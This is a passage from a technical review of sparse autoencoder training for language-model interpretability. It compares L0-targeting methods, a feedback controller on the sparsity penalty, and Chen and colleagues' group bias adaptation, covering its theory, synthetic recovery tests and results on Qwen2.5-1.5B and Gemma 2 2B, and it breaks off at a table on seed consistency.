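$P$ has degree 9 and $Q$ has degree 8. All latents share the 18 trainable coefficients and the two scales, $C_{\text{in}}$ and $C_{\text{out}}$. $Q$ is always at least 1, so a latent fires exactly when $P$ is positive. If $P(t)$ were $t - 0.4$ and $C_{\text{in}}$ were 1, every latent would fire when its pre-activation exceeded 0.4, and changing the constant to −0.3 would lower that cut-off to 0.3.

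Because the latents share one function, differences in their cut-offs must come from their encoder weights and biases. Yin and colleagues start from an already trained SAE, the teacher. If the teacher is a JumpReLU SAE, they divide each latent's encoder weights and bias by its threshold, then subtract 1 from the bias and multiply the dictionary direction by the threshold. The bias now controls when the latent fires. For a latent with threshold 0.4 and bias 0, a projection of 0.9 gives a pre-activation of $0.9/0.4 - 1 = 1.25$. They set up the shared function to approximate a jump that adds the 1 back, giving 2.25, and the dictionary direction, now 0.4 times as long, brings the contribution back to $0.4 \times 2.25 = 0.9$.

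The target for fine-tuning is the teacher's own L0, multiplied by an adjustable factor $\rho$ that starts at or near 1. A true count has no useful gradient, so Yin and colleagues use a soft count, in which each latent contributes a number between 0 and 1 according to how far it is above or below the point of firing. This count can be wrong in two ways:

- **Near misses:** in the first version, an inactive latent whose value before the final cut at zero was only slightly negative still counted as partly active. For SAEs with a true L0 of 160, the soft count read 190 to 209, and training made them too sparse. For JumpReLU and TopK teachers, Yin and colleagues therefore measure the distance from the pre-activation at which $P$ crosses zero.
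- **A second firing range:** a polynomial of degree 9 can become positive again far from that crossing. In one run, almost every latent fired on strongly negative pre-activations while the soft count still matched the target. An extra penalty now prevents this.

Even with these corrections, L0 doesn't match the target exactly. Yin and colleagues measure it after training, and if it is off by more than 1%, they adjust $\rho$ and train again, up to three times. Most of the final SAEs are within 1% of the teacher's L0, and the exceptions are up to 5% sparser. For example, one ReLU teacher on Pythia-160M had an L0 of 192, and the fine-tuned SAE reached 185.

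Repeating the run is practical here because fine-tuning uses only about 20 million tokens and takes at most about 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card. For an SAE trained from scratch on billions of tokens, repeating the run would bring back the search for the right penalty that setting a target L0 is supposed to avoid.

Matching L0 allows a fair comparison of reconstruction error. For a ReLU teacher with an L0 of 122, fine-tuning lowered the error from 2.60 to 1.69. Fine-tuning with the activation function frozen lowered it only to 2.54, so most of the gain came from the trainable function, which had developed a smooth jump near zero. The error fell much less for JumpReLU and TopK teachers at an L0 of about 160, from 1.34 to 1.31 and from 1.30 to 1.24 respectively. Yin and colleagues did not study whether the latents became easier to interpret.

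### Feedback on the coefficient

The other method keeps the ordinary L1 or L0 penalty and multiplies its coefficient by a factor $m$ that changes during training. *SynthSAEBench* gives a complete controller of this kind. After each batch, with measured L0 $\ell_t$ and target $\ell^*$, it does the following:

1. Smooth the measured L0: $\bar{\ell}_t = 0.99\, \bar{\ell}_{t-1} + 0.01\, \ell_t$.
2. Smooth its rate of change: $r_t = 0.95\, r_{t-1} + 0.05\, (\bar{\ell}_t - \bar{\ell}_{t-1})$.
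3. Set the gain $g$ to 0.01 if L0 is moving towards the target, which is the case when $(\bar{\ell}_t - \ell^*)\, r_t < 0$. Otherwise set $g$ to 1.
4. Compute the size of the adjustment:

$$\Delta = 0.0003 \, g \, \tanh\left( 10 \left| \frac{\bar{\ell}_t - \ell^*}{\ell^*} \right| \right).$$

5. Multiply $m$ by $1 + \Delta$ if $\bar{\ell}_t$ is above the target, or by $1 - \Delta$ if it is below, and keep $m$ between 0.01 and 100.

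The next batch uses the coefficient $\lambda m$. The table shows four updates with invented numbers. The target is 25, and the starting values are $\bar{\ell} = 30$, $r = 0.001$ and $m = 1$. The batch values are chosen to show the gain switching, so they probably vary more than real ones would.

| Batch L0 | Smoothed L0 | Smoothed rate | Gain | $\Delta$ | New $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 30.020 | 0.00195 | 1 | 0.000289 | 1.000289 |
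| 26 | 29.980 | −0.00016 | 0.01 | 0.000003 | 1.000292 |
| 27 | 29.950 | −0.00164 | 0.01 | 0.000003 | 1.000295 |
| 35 | 30.001 | 0.00097 | 1 | 0.000289 | 1.000584 |

L0 is too high throughout, so $m$ rises at every step. In the second and third steps, $m$ barely rises because L0 is already falling. This damping reduces the risk of overshoot, since L0 responds to a new coefficient only after a delay.

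At full gain and far from the target, $m$ doubles in about 2,300 steps. The benchmark's runs last about 195,000 steps, which is long enough to correct a poor starting coefficient. At the reduced gain, doubling would take about 231,000 steps, longer than the run itself. Close to the target, the tanh makes the adjustments smaller. An error of 10% gives 76% of the maximum adjustment, and an error of 1% gives 10%.

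This is integral control, in which $m$ accumulates past errors. When L0 reaches the target, $m$ stops changing but holds its value, so the penalty can keep balancing the reconstruction error. The gradient of the squared penalty vanishes at the target, so that penalty can balance the reconstruction error only while L0 stays above the target.

SynthSAEBench uses the controller for JumpReLU SAEs from the first step, with a starting coefficient of 1. For L1 SAEs, the coefficient first rises linearly over a third of training, and then the controller adjusts it. This allows SynthSAEBench to compare both kinds of SAE with BatchTopK at matched L0 values from 15 to 45.

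The limits on $m$ restrict how far the controller can correct the starting coefficient. If activations are ten times as large, an L0 penalty needs a coefficient a hundred times as large, which takes $m$ to its upper limit. The coefficient also stays positive, so the controller can weaken the pressure towards sparsity but can't reverse it. In the two noisiest JumpReLU runs described above, L0 stayed too low even though the squared penalty was already pushing thresholds down, so feedback on $\lambda$ would probably not have raised L0 enough. The benchmark's learning rate falls to zero over the last third of training, so a late change in $m$ has little effect on L0.

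### A simpler rule

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, use a cruder controller. Their SAE represents a whole step of a model's written reasoning instead of the activations at one token, and its decoder is a small language model that reconstructs the step's text. They average the measured sparsity over a window of training, then multiply $\lambda$ by 1.01 if the average is above the target or by 0.99 if it is below, keeping $\lambda$ within fixed bounds.

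The rule always changes $\lambda$ by 1%, whatever the size of the error, so $\lambda$ keeps moving up and down around its final value. The rule also ignores whether L0 is rising or falling. Suppose the target is 10 and L0 averages 14, 12, 10.5 and 9.5 over four successive windows. The rule raises $\lambda$ three times and lowers it once, for a net rise of 2%. The SynthSAEBench controller would almost stop raising $\lambda$ once L0 started to fall.

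More importantly, Yang and colleagues control the L1 norm, which is the sum of the outputs, rather than the number of active latents. With a target of 10, their SAE based on Qwen2.5-0.5B activated 29% of its dimensions on average, and the one based on Llama-3.2-1B activated 16%. If the sparse vectors are as wide as these models' hidden states (896 and 2,048 dimensions), that is about 260 and 320 active dimensions for the same target. An L1 target can be met with many small outputs or a few large ones. Yang and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each dimension, which limits the use of many small outputs by making very small ones unreliable.

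The controller removes the need to tune $\lambda$, but the choice of target still matters. Yang and colleagues tested how well text patterns predicted when each dimension was active. On a set of grade-school maths problems, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 79 with a target L0 of 10, 61 with 5 and 53 with 3.

### The frequencies remain free

A target L0 fixes the sum of the latents' activation frequencies but not how that sum is divided among them. Both methods apply the same coefficient to every latent, whether it fires on half of all tokens or almost never. In a JumpReLU SAE, changing the coefficient most affects the latents with the most pre-activations near their thresholds, which may not be the ones whose frequencies are furthest from a sensible value. The change has no effect on a latent with no pre-activations near its threshold.

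Activations can be divided very differently among latents at nearly the same L0. One of the TopK teachers that Yin and colleagues fine-tuned had 4,096 latents and an L0 of 640. In a test on about 4 million tokens, only 23% of its latents ever fired, and those fired on 67% of tokens on average. After fine-tuning, L0 was 639 and every latent fired at least once, on 16% of tokens on average.

In the second result, from *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, the TopK baselines kept 256 of 2,048 latents active, which fixed the average frequency at 12.5%. In the plain version, 75% of the latents fired at less than a tenth of that rate. With an added penalty on the squares of the outputs, almost none did, but explained variance fell from 0.900 to 0.846. Controlling individual frequencies requires a separate error signal for each latent. Bias adaptation provides this by comparing each latent's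 frequency with a target, then adjusts the latent's bias accordingly.

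## Why a latent's activation frequency should match its feature's frequency

In a perfect SAE, each latent fires exactly when its feature is present, so a feature that occurs on 1% of tokens has a latent that fires on 1% of tokens. Chen and colleagues argue the converse, that a latent held near a given activation frequency during training will tend to learn a feature that occurs about that often. Bias adaptation depends on this claim. It lowers the bias of a latent that fires more often than its target and raises the bias of one that almost never fires, while the reconstruction error determines what the latent detects. The evidence comes from a theorem about an idealised training process and from experiments on synthetic data, where researchers know the true features.

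### The data model

Chen and colleagues assume that activations are sparse sums of features. They collect $N$ activation vectors of $d$ dimensions as the rows of a matrix $X$, and $n$ feature directions as the rows of a matrix $V$. Then

$$X = HV, \qquad x_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H_{\ell i}\, v_i .$$

The entry $H_{\ell i}$ is the size of feature $i$ on input $\ell$. Each row of $H$ has at most $s$ nonzero entries. No entry is negative, because the opposite of a direction would usually represent a different or even contradictory concept. For a sentence about a detective who finds a muddy footprint near a broken window, an activation vector might be the sum of a "muddy footprint" feature and a "broken window" feature. The SAE has to recover $V$ from $X$ alone.

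A feature's frequency $f_i$ is the fraction of inputs on which its coefficient is positive. If every input contains $s$ features chosen at random, all features have the same frequency, $f = s/n$.

### Which features the data can determine

Even unlimited data can't determine $V$ completely. Three kinds of change leave the product $HV$ the same:

- **Order:** swapping two features, along with their columns in $H$.
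- **Scale:** doubling a feature's length and halving its coefficients.
- **Splitting:** replacing one feature with several that each cover part of it.

In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues prove that the data determine the features under certain conditions, in the sense that any other factorisation meeting those conditions gives nearly the same directions after reordering, rescaling and merging the split features. Each input must contain few features, each feature must have a substantial average size when present, and different features must be nearly perpendicular. The result doesn't require knowing $n$ in advance.

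The fourth condition is harder to meet in language. For every pair of features, the share of inputs containing feature $i$ that also contain feature $j$ must be far below $1/\sqrt{n}$. With a million features, this limit is 0.1%. If two features occur independently, the share equals the frequency of feature $j$, so every feature must occur on far fewer than 0.1% of tokens. The condition therefore excludes common features. But Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), the version of bias adaptation that divides the latents into groups with different target frequencies, is meant to capture them too, with targets as high as 50% for some groups.

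Chen and colleagues trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on synthetic data with 256 features in 48 dimensions. Recovery fell sharply as the highest co-occurrence approached the limit of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 6.25% for $n = 256$ features.

Related concepts can violate the condition completely. Suppose a feature $a$ always occurs with either $b$ or $-b$, so the only inputs are $a + b$ and $a - b$. An SAE can reconstruct both perfectly with one latent for each sum and no latent for $a$ alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that GBA has no mechanism to prevent this, and that their theory excludes such hierarchies by assuming that features occur together at random.

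### Measuring recovery

With synthetic data, researchers can compare the learned directions with the true ones. The feature recovery rate (FRR) is the fraction of features that have at least one sufficiently similar latent:

$$\text{FRR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\, \max_{m} \left| \cos(w_m, v_i) \right| \ge \tau \,\right].$$

Chen and colleagues usually choose the threshold $\tau$ so that a latent counts for a feature only if the angle between them is at most a third of the smallest angle between any two features. This prevents a latent from counting for two features. In the experiment with 256 features, $\tau$ was 0.946, the cosine of about 19 degrees, so the closest two features were about 57 degrees apart.

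FRR doesn't penalize latents that match no feature, so an SAE can score 100% even if most of its latents are useless. It also compares only directions, so a latent that points along a feature counts as a match even if it fires on many inputs that don't contain that feature.

### Neuron resonance

To test whether frequency affects recovery, Chen and colleagues generated inputs with exactly three active features each and trained SAEs whose latents all had the same target frequency $p$. They varied $p$ and the number of dimensions $d$. One set of runs used 128 features and 512 latents, and the other used 65,536 features and about 262,000 latents.

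Recovery succeeded when $p$ lay in a band that started near the feature frequency $f$ and extended above it. Chen and colleagues call this neuron resonance, using "neuron" for a latent, by analogy with tuning a radio. From their theory they derive an approximate formula for the band:

$$f \lesssim p \lesssim \min\left( \sqrt{f},\; d f \right).$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ means the formula omits logarithmic factors. When $d$ is above roughly $\sqrt{n}$, the upper limit is $\sqrt{f}$. Below that, the limit is $df$, so the band narrows as $d$ falls. The experiments showed the same pattern, although with 128 features the SAEs also recovered features in some settings outside the predicted band. Chen and colleagues point out that this is consistent with their theory, which gives only sufficient conditions.

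The table applies the formula to inputs with three active features. The dimensions are illustrative.

| Features | Dimensions | Feature frequency | Upper limit for $p$ | Upper limit ÷ frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4 | 2.3% | 9.4% | 4 |
| 128 | 42 | 2.3% | 15% | 6.5 |
| 65,536 | 16 | 0.0046% | 0.073% | 16 |
| 65,536 | 64 | 0.0046% | 0.29% | 64 |
| 65,536 | 512 | 0.0046% | 0.68% | 148 |

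The band narrows when the number of dimensions $d$ falls and the number of features $n$ stays the same, but it can still be wide as a ratio. With 65,536 features in 16 dimensions (heavy superposition), the target can be up to 16 times the feature's frequency. With 128 features in 42 dimensions (light superposition), it can be up to 6.5 times the frequency.

### The recovery theorem

Chen and colleagues also prove that this kind of training can recover every feature. The theorem makes these assumptions:

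- **Features:** every entry of $V$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution.
- **Inputs:** each input contains exactly $s$ features, chosen at random, all with the coefficient $1/\sqrt{s}$. The number $s$ doesn't grow with $n$.
- **Latents:** there is one group, and all its latents have the same target frequency $p$.
- **Training:** the SAE learns by spherical gradient descent, which rescales each latent's weight vector to length 1 after every step.

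The number of latents $M$ and the target frequency must satisfy

$$M \gtrsim n\, p^{-s/(1-\varepsilon)^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{n} \lesssim p \lesssim \min\left\{ n^{-(1+1/s)/2},\; n^{-2(1+\varepsilon)^2/s},\; \frac{d^{\,1-\varsigma}}{n} \right\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\varsigma$ are small constants. (The theorem as printed lacks the minus sign in the first exponent, but the explanation below it includes the sign.) With a large enough learning rate, every feature then has at least one latent whose cosine similarity with it approaches 1 as $n$ grows. This happens within $1/\varsigma$ steps, with probability at least $1 - n^{-4\varepsilon}$.

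For large $s$, the condition on $p$ reduces to the simpler band above. For $s = 3$, the upper limit is about $n^{-2/3}$ or lower, which is stricter than $\sqrt{f}$. For $s = 1$ or $s = 2$, the second limit is below $1/n$, so no target satisfies the condition. Inputs with fewer features should be easier to separate, so this part of the condition is probably a result of the proof method rather than a real obstacle.

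The proof uses a well-chosen bias that stays fixed. Because the features are Gaussian and the weight vectors have length 1, a latent's projections have a standard deviation of about 1 throughout the few steps of training, so a bias of −2.33 makes the latent fire on about 1% of inputs. In real training, the distribution of the projections changes, so the bias has to be adjusted using feedback.

### Where the upper limit comes from

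At the start of training, latents point in random directions. If there are enough of them, each feature has one latent that starts unusually close to it and not too close to any other feature. At each step, gradient descent moves this latent towards a weighted sum of the inputs on which it fires. Inputs that contain the feature are overrepresented in this sum, so the latent turns towards the feature.

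Let $\alpha_t$ be the cosine similarity between the latent and its feature after $t$ steps. Ignoring noise and logarithmic factors, Chen and colleagues show that

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_t} \le 1 + \frac{p}{f d} \cdot \frac{1}{\alpha_{t-1}} .$$

If $d = 100$, $f = 1\%$ and $p = 2\%$, then $p/(fd)$ is 0.02. A random direction in 100 dimensions typically starts with a cosine of about 0.1. The bound guarantees a cosine of at least $1/(1 + 0.02 \times 10)$, or 0.83, after one step and at least 0.98 after two. If $p$ equalled $fd$, this ratio would be 1 and the bound would not guarantee any progress. A latent that fires too often averages over too many inputs that lack the feature. The other upper limits come from the need to control noise from the remaining features.

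A latent can recover its feature's direction and still fire mostly on inputs that don't contain the feature. In the theorem's setting, the bias stays fixed, so the latent continues to fire on a fraction $p$ of the inputs without its feature. With $n = 65{,}536$ features, $s = 3$ and $p = n^{-2/3}$, or 0.062%, the feature occurs on only 0.0046% of inputs, so at most about 7% of the inputs that activate the latent contain it. An interpretable latent needs an activation frequency much closer to the feature's frequency $f$ than the band requires.

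### How many latents the theorem requires

The width condition is the theorem's biggest practical problem. In their experiments with 384 features in 100 dimensions, Chen and colleagues used 1,024 latents when each input contained three features. To make the condition as easy as possible to meet, set $\varepsilon$ to zero, ignore logarithmic factors and choose the highest target that the theorem allows, $p = n^{-2/3}$. The condition then becomes

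$$M \gtrsim n \left( n^{-2/3} \right)^{-3} = n^3 = 384^3 \approx 57 \text{ million}.$$

That is about 55,000 times as many latents as the experiment used. The experiment's actual target was lower, at 1%, and the condition requires 384 million latents for that target.

At a target of 1%, each additional active feature per input multiplies the required $M$ by 100, so inputs with 20 features of equal size would need $n \times 10^{40}$ latents. A feature that is sometimes much stronger than the others is easier to find. If its coefficient is at least ½ on a reasonable share of the inputs that contain it, the exponent on 100 falls from 20 to 4, and finding that feature requires $n \times 10^8$ latents.

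Chen and colleagues explain the discrepancy by how latents interact. In their proof, they make the SAE's output vanishingly small so that each latent learns as if it were alone. Many latents can then learn the same feature, so recovering every feature depends on having enough latents that happen to start in favorable directions. In ordinary training, once a latent has learned a feature, the reconstruction includes it and the remaining error does not. Other latents would then reduce the error little by learning it again, so a few latents per feature can be enough.

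This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the case for bias adaptation. If the interaction between latents accounts for most of the success in practice, the theorem leaves out the main cause. Latents interact in the same way in every SAE trained on reconstruction error, whatever rule sets its sparsity. The theorem supports the idea that a suitable frequency helps a latent find its feature, but it doesn't show that targeting frequencies works better than TopK or a learned threshold.

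### Whether language models fall in the narrow-band regime

Chen and colleagues expect language models to have a narrow band because they contain many more features than dimensions. But the formula's narrow regime requires $d < \sqrt{n}$, so $n$ has to exceed $d^2$ and not just $d$. Their main experiments use Qwen2.5-1.5B activations with 1,536 dimensions, for which the boundary is

$$n > 1{,}536^2 \approx 2.4 \text{ million}.$$

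A layer with 100,000 features would have 65 times as many features as dimensions and still fall in the wide-band regime.

Nobody knows how many features such a layer has. If it has more than 2.4 million, the SAEs in these experiments, with about 66,000 latents, could recover fewer than 3% of them, and the theorem wouldn't apply because it requires more latents than features. If the number of features is closer to the number of latents, the narrow-band regime doesn't apply.

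Even in the narrow regime, the formula allows a target of up to $d$ times the feature's frequency, or 1,536 times for this model. GBA usually uses ten targets, from 50% down to 0.1%, spaced only a factor of 2 apart. The formula doesn't justify such fine spacing, although the omitted logarithmic factors could make the real band much narrower.

### Features with unequal frequencies

The theorem also assumes that all features are about equally common. In practice they are not, which is why GBA uses several groups. Chen and colleagues tested unequal frequencies separately by dividing 384 features into a common half and a rare half, then varying the ratio between the halves' frequencies while keeping the average frequency constant. They compared plain bias adaptation (BA), which has one target, with GBA using four targets.

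BA's recovery dropped considerably once the rare features were less than 0.3 times as frequent as the common ones. GBA also recovered rare features less well than common ones, but still found a sizeable share of the rare ones at ratios below 0.1. When Chen and colleagues made half the features weaker instead of rarer, grouping gave no clear advantage. This supports their explanation that the groups help specifically with differences in frequency.

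The results fit the general idea of resonance better than they fit the formula. At a ratio of 0.3, the rare features occurred on about 0.36% of inputs, and the formula allows targets between 0.36% and 6% for them. BA's target of 1% was well inside this range, but its recovery was already starting to fail. Either the logarithmic factors matter a lot at this scale or competition from common features makes rare ones harder to learn. Either way, the experiment supports closely spaced targets more strongly than the theorem does.

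### A test with sparse and dense inputs

In another synthetic test, Chen and colleagues compared GBA with TopK on data generated from 128 features in 42 dimensions. Half of the inputs contained three features and the other half contained 20, so TopK's fixed number of active latents could not suit both. All SAEs had 8,192 latents. The table gives the share of features recovered at two cosine thresholds.

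| Method | Setting | Cosine of at least 0.9 | Cosine of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 active latents | 98.4% | 100% |
| TopK | 30 active latents | 24.2% | 98.4% |
| TopK | 50 active latents | 23.4% | 94.5% |
| GBA | targets from 0.1% to 50% | 100% | 100% |
| GBA | targets from 0.1% to 1% | 3.9% | 38.3% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that TopK needs careful tuning but GBA with its usual range does not. They describe the three values of K as reasonable guesses for the average number of active features. The true average is $(3 + 20)/2 = 11.5$, so even the lowest K is 74% too high. TopK did almost perfectly at the lowest K and got worse as K moved further from the average. Chen and colleagues argue that K = 10 would be too small for the dense inputs, but they did not test it or any other K near 11.5.

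The test also did not include BatchTopK, which would have been the more relevant comparison because it was designed for inputs that, like these, differ in how many features they contain. Every feature in the test has the same frequency, about 9%, so the test doesn't show whether several targets help when features have different frequencies.

GBA may also have activated far more latents per input than TopK. Its ten target frequencies average about 10%, so if all 8,192 latents fired at their targets, L0 would be about 820, compared with 20 to 50 for TopK. The real L0 may have been much lower, because latents can fire less often than their targets. But the published results for this test include only recovery rates, and FRR doesn't penalise extra activity.

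The last row is the best evidence for resonance in this test. When GBA's highest target was 1%, about a ninth of the features' frequency, recovery at the stricter threshold fell from 100% to 3.9%. This agrees with the lower limit of the formula's band, which runs from 9% to 30%. It also shows that GBA depends on its own settings. At the looser threshold, the wrong targets reduced GBA's recovery much more than a K of 50 reduced TopK's. GBA's advantage is that its usual range of targets is wide enough to include most plausible frequencies. In the successful run, the targets of about 13% and 25% were within the band, so about 1,600 latents had suitable targets for only 128 features.

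### Two other theories of recovery

Other researchers have asked whether an SAE that minimises its loss recovers the true features, but they did not consider activation frequencies. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the best solution under superposition. In this solution, the encoder directions equal the feature directions, up to reordering and unused latents. But the outputs can be wrong, because each latent also picks up interference from the other active features.

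In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, features that are not neighbours are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If two of them are active at size 1, each has a projection of $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$ on its latent. Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking. If the sizes are 1 and 0.5, the weaker feature's projection is $0.5 - 0.81 = -0.31$, which a ReLU turns into zero. They call this feature vanishing.

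This shrinkage has a different cause from the shrinkage an L1 penalty produces, and lowering the bias would make it worse. Cui and colleagues find that SAEs generally fail to recover the true feature sizes unless features are extremely sparse and so rarely overlap. FRR would not detect this failure, because all the directions in the example are correct.

Cui and colleagues propose a reweighted SAE, which gives dimensions of the activations that mostly carry one feature a weight near 1 in the reconstruction error and those that mix several a lower weight. This reduces the effect of negative interference. The true features are unknown in a real model, so they choose the weights using indirect signs such as a dimension's variance or semantic consistency. They report more interpretable latents on language and vision models. The method changes how much each error counts and could, in principle,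 be combined with any rule for setting biases.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, build a common framework for SAEs and related methods. It includes transcoders, which predict one layer's activations from another's, and crosscoders, which reconstruct several layers or models together. The general encoder in this framework has no bias. Each feature is absent with the same probability $S$, and as $S$ approaches 1 the loss becomes

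$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - S) \sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i \left\lVert v_i - \hat{x}(v_i) \right\rVert_2^2 + O\left( (1-S)^2 \right)$$

for an ordinary SAE. Here $\hat{x}(v_i)$ is the reconstruction of feature $i$ on its own, and $M_i$ depends on how often the feature occurs alone and how large it is. The main term is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs every feature perfectly in isolation.

Tang and colleagues consider this a good approximation for real networks because $S$ is close to 1. But the approximation requires most non-empty inputs to contain a single feature, so the average number of active features, $n(1 - S)$, must be well below 1. With 100,000 features and $S = 0.9995$, an input contains 50 features on average. If they occur independently, only about one input in $10^{20}$ contains exactly one. The theorem of Chen and colleagues is more realistic because it allows several features at once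 and analyzes the training process, but it requires an enormous number of latents. All three theories assume features of equal or similar frequency, so none covers the unequal frequencies that motivate GBA's groups.

The framework of Tang and colleagues is more useful for explaining how training gets stuck. Suppose there are two features and two latents, and only the latent with the larger pre-activation fires. If the first latent has the larger pre-activation for both features, the second never fires, so it gets no gradient. The best dictionary direction for the first latent is then a weighted average of the two features. If the features are perpendicular, have length 1, are equally common and activate the latent equally, this average leaves a squared error of 0.5 on each. Small changes to the weights can't reduce the error, so gradient descent stays there, even though a solution with zero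 error exists.

This problem would be visible in the activation frequencies. If each feature occurs alone with frequency $f$, the first latent fires on a fraction $2f$ of inputs and the second never fires. Bias adaptation could correct both by lowering the first latent's bias until it stops firing on one of the features, and raising the second latent's bias until it starts firing on that feature. But adaptation would lower the first latent's bias only if the target frequency were below $2f$. Preventing two features from sharing a latent can therefore require a target much closer to $f$ than the band's upper limit is.

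## How bias adaptation performs on language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers can't measure feature recovery as they do on synthetic data. Chen and colleagues instead judged GBA on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B by indirect measures, such as how well it reconstructs activations at a given sparsity and how closely two training runs agree.

### The update rule

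In GBA, gradient descent trains the weights on the reconstruction error alone and leaves the encoder biases untouched. A separate rule adjusts the biases about every 40,000 tokens. For latent $i$ in group $k$ with target $p_k$, it uses the latent's activation frequency over those tokens, $\hat{p}_i$, and its largest pre-activation, $r_i$:

$$b_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \max(b_i - 0.01\, r_i,\; -1) & \text{if } \hat{p}_i > p_k, \\ \min(b_i + 0.01\, \bar{r}_k,\; 0) & \text{if } \hat{p}_i < 10^{-6}, \\ b_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

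Here $\bar{r}_k$ is the average of $r_i$ over the latents in the group that fired at all.

Suppose a latent has a target of 1%, fires on 3% of tokens and has a largest pre-activation of 0.5. The rule lowers its bias by 0.005, and keeps lowering it at each update until the latent fires on 1% of tokens or fewer. If a latent with the same target fires on only 0.2% of tokens, the rule leaves its bias unchanged. A single firing in 40,000 tokens is a frequency of 0.0025%, so the rule raises a bias only when the latent has not fired at all. The target is therefore an upper limit, and most latents can settle at any frequency below it.

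Latents seem to end up firing far less often than their targets. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues used ten groups by default, with targets from 10% down to 0.1%. If all 66,000 latents fired at their targets, L0 would be about 1,640. But GBA's reconstruction error was similar to that of TopK with K = 300, and the two methods have similar errors at equal sparsity, so GBA's L0 was probably near 300. A likely reason is that latents become more selective as their weights improve, after the rule has already lowered their biases. But the recovery theorem assumes that latents fire at a chosen frequency throughout training.

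### The frontier on Qwen2.5-1.5B

Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 66,000 latents on the outputs of the feedforward (MLP) blocks in layers 2, 13 and 26 of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. The training text came from the GitHub and Wikipedia parts of the Pile, a public text collection. They trained each SAE for eight passes over roughly 100 million tokens.

The comparison included TopK with K from 50 to 600, an L1 penalty with coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1, and BA with single targets from 0.3% to 10%. At equal sparsity, GBA's error was about the same as TopK's and clearly lower than L1's or BA's. The paper shows these results as curves, without a table of errors.

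GBA and BA differ only in the number of targets, so the gap between their results is good evidence that using a range of targets helps on real activations as well as on synthetic ones.

All four methods used a form of JumpReLU that, like ProLU, lets a negative bias act as a threshold without reducing the output. When Chen and colleagues replaced this with an ordinary ReLU at layer 26, TopK and L1 performed about the same, but GBA got much worse. With a ReLU, lowering a bias also shrinks the output, so the SAE needs more latents to compensate.

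GBA sets these thresholds with a feedback rule, so it uses no straight-through estimator and has no bandwidth to choose. Choosing the bandwidth was a major source of trouble in the JumpReLU recipes.

The Qwen experiments don't include a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 penalty, so they can't show whether thresholds set by the feedback rule work better than learned ones. They also leave out BatchTopK, as does the synthetic test with sparse and dense inputs.

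### Two ways to count TopK's active latents

A TopK SAE often has more than K positive pre-activations, so counting its active latents before selection often gives a higher number than counting them after. Chen and colleagues plotted TopK's sparsity both ways. TopK and GBA perform about equally when active latents are counted after selection. Counting them before selection makes the same TopK SAEs appear much less sparse without changing their errors, so GBA looks significantly better.

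In the earlier TopK example with K = 2, input A has five positive pre-activations, but only two latents remain active after selection. For GBA and L1, the two counts are equal because every latent with a positive pre-activation contributes to the reconstruction.

The count after selection is the right one for this comparison because the discarded latents add nothing to the reconstruction and don't appear in the SAE outputs that researchers study. Chen and colleagues also use this count by default, so their main result is a tie with TopK.

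Chen and colleagues also compared individual latents from GBA with latents from TopK at K = 300. They report that TopK's most selective latents fire more often, and conclude that GBA captures rare features more effectively. But they define a latent's frequency as the share of tokens on which its pre-activation is not negative, before TopK selects which latents to keep. This overstates how often a TopK latent is active. GBA may still be better at rare features, but we can't tell from these plots.

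### Is GBA nearly tuning-free?

Chen and colleagues describe GBA as "nearly tuning-free", based on an ablation at layer 26 on GitHub text. They tried 3, 10 and 20 groups, highest targets of 5%, 10%, 30% and 50%, and lowest targets of 0.01%, 0.1% and 0.5%.

The highest target affected the results more than the lowest target or the number of groups. When it was 5%, the error was higher, probably because too few latents could fire often enough to represent common features. As it rose to 50%, the results for different lowest targets and group counts converged on TopK's curve. Error and sparsity were stable with 10 or more groups. With only three groups, a third of the latents had the highest target, so activations were denser and the error was lower.

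Chen and colleagues therefore recommend a highest target of 50%, a lowest target between 0.01% and 0.1%, and many groups. A target above 50% would have little effect, because a latent with random weights and a bias of zero fires on about half of all inputs and the rule never raises a bias above zero.

The ablation supports a limited version of the claim. At this one layer, a researcher who follows the recommendation can expect a result close to TopK's frontier. But the researcher also has to choose a point on that frontier, which is harder with GBA than with TopK. Chen and colleagues contrast their method with a search for K between 50 and 600. Each K in that range gives a usable SAE with a known L0, so the search isn't tuning in the usual sense.

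Reaching different L0 values on Gemma 2 2B required changing the lowest target, the number of latents in each group and the rate at which silent latents recover. These changes gave L0 values from 133 to 695. At an L0 of 133, 28% of the latents were dead. Pushing the settings further no longer lowered L0 effectively, and more than half of the latents died.

Chen and colleagues attribute the limit to batch sizes that are too small for very low targets. With a target of 0.01%, the rule allows only four firings in 40,000 tokens, and a count that small varies a lot by chance. A latent for a feature that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would be silent in about two thirds of samples of that size, and the rule would raise its bias each time, even if the latent already fired when it should.

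GBA therefore needs almost no tuning if an L0 of a few hundred is acceptable for a dictionary of this size, but another method is a better choice for an L0 of 50.

### Consistency across seeds

Paulo and Belrose's finding that TopK SAEs learn different latents from different seeds is one of the reasons Chen and colleagues give for developing GBA. They measure agreement between two runs with the maximum cosine similarity (MCS). For each latent in one run, this is the similarity of its closest match in the other:

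$$\text{MCS}(i) = \max_{j}\; \cos(w_i, w'_j),$$

where $w_i$ is the latent's direction in the first run and $w'_j$ ranges over all directions in the second. They trained six SAEs per method at layer 26 and averaged over the 15 possible pairs. The table gives the share of latents with an MCS above 0.9, first for those with the highest maximum activations and then for larger groups. The last two columns convert the shares into approximate numbers of latents.

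| Latents included | GBA | TopK | GBA, number | TopK, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
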